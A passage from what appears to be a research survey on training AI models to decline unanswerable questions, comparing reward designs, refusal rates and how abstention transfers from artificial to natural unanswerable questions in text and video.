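|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100.0% | 41.0% |

The models behaved much as the rule predicts. At −0.5, declining is never the better choice, because even a random guess is right 25% of the time, and neither model declined. At 0.3, Granite declined every question. That is the best policy under this reward if Granite can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, because it had been right on only 46.8% of the questions when it had to answer. So the result doesn't necessarily mean that training failed.

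Qwen kept answering most questions. At the 0.3 setting, its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. Its risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, fell from 32.5% to about 18%. It would probably have got nearly half of the declined questions right, a result of requiring 65% confidence. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

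A fixed reward therefore suits some models and questions better than others. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information, varies the reward by question. Declining earns more when the agent is unlikely to succeed, and a penalty discourages it from declining every question. *TIAR* (2026) also adjusts the reward, inverting the signal according to the model's own sampled attempts.

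*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for declining an unanswerable question and for explaining what is missing. One of its problems defines $x$ and asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. Declining such a question earns 0.3, and correctly identifying what is missing earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and declining earns −1.

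The last value matters because the model can't be sure which kind of question it has. Suppose it thinks a question is unanswerable with probability $u$ and would get it right half the time if it is answerable. If it can also name the gap, declining pays when

$$u - \lambda(1-u) > 0.5\,(1-u)$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a needless refusal. Without a penalty, the model should decline once $u$ exceeds 33%. With a penalty of 1, it should wait until $u$ exceeds 60%.

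The experiments show the same effect. Before training, the three-billion-parameter text model declined 9.4% of unanswerable questions and 18.8% of answerable ones. Training without the penalty raised these rates to 82.4% and 36.2%. With the full penalty, they were 68.1% and 20.4%, and accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. Supervised fine-tuning on more examples, with reasoning written by a larger model, gave rates of 78.4% and 24.1%, but accuracy fell to 47.1%. The penalty thus improved the balance between correct and false refusals but lost some correct ones, as preference optimization did for the video models.

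These are all text models. With video, rewarding a model for declining could reinforce its reliance on a text clue, just as supervised training can. To prevent this, each question would need to appear both with a video that contains the answer and with one that doesn't.

### From artificial mismatches to natural gaps

A displaced or perturbed question is usually about something that isn't in the video. When a question can't be answered in ordinary use, the person or object is often there, but a hand covers it, the print is too small, or the clip ends too soon. A model trained to detect the first kind of problem may not detect the second.

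Models without special training already decline questions about a black screen more often than unanswerable questions about natural clips. Under the plain prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B declined 89.2% of questions about a black screen but only 26.5% of ClueProbe's unanswerable questions about natural clips. A black screen is obviously abnormal, but a clip of the right scene looks normal, so the model has to check whether it contains the answer.

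Yoon and colleagues provide the closest test of transfer. They had people write 100 unanswerable questions about videos from MSR-VTT, a collection not used in the training. Video-LLaVA newly declined 43% of them after supervised fine-tuning and 40% after preference optimization, compared with 66% and 59% on the original test. For VLM-RLAIF, the rates were 45% and 43%, compared with 67% and 64%. About two thirds of the effect carried over. The drop is too large to be chance, but it could have several causes because the videos, the style of the questions and probably their difficulty all changed at once. Yoon and colleagues also don't sort the new questions by why they lack an answer, so the test doesn't separate false premises from natural gaps.

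How well a model learns to decline other kinds of faulty questions can also depend on which kind it trains on. In image experiments by Miyai and colleagues, a model trained only to reject questions with unrelated answer options still failed to reject most questions paired with the wrong image.

Research on reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage of text, faced the same problem earlier. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) argued that existing datasets either had no unanswerable questions or used automatically generated ones that were easy to spot. They had people write over 50,000 unanswerable questions that look answerable, and added them to the SQuAD dataset to make SQuAD 2.0. A strong system scored 86% on the old version and 66% on the new one, measured by word overlap with the correct answer.

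Even these questions had patterns. *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) cites a 2019 analysis by Yatskar, which found that many relied on false premises, jumbled names or a change of topic and were generally easy to detect. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) reports a 2021 finding by Sulem and colleagues that models trained on SQuAD 2.0 did poorly on examples from other domains. It also cites a 2021 finding by Asai and Choi that questions which happened to have no answer remained hard, even though models had surpassed people on questions written to deceive models.

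Those models are old, and current ones may transfer better. *Abstain-R1* reports more recent results. On its own test, training raised the refusal rate for unanswerable questions by 59 points, closing 65% of the gap to a perfect rate. On two benchmarks that the model had not trained on, the rate rose from 30.0 to 40.1%, closing 14% of the gap, and from 82.3 to 91.4%, closing 51%. The behavior carried over to both benchmarks, but the improvement on the first was small compared with that on the original test.

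For video, the fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show whether artificial mismatches can teach a model to decline questions with natural gaps, because they trained on natural gaps from the start. A small change would test this: train one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on their 194 unanswerable questions and another on the same number of displaced and perturbed questions about the same videos, with everything else equal. If both copies declined about as many of ClueProbe's unanswerable questions, with equally few false refusals, artificial mismatches could replace questions that people have to write by hand. If the second copy declined only questions with false premises or about the wrong video, developers would need natural gaps in the training data.
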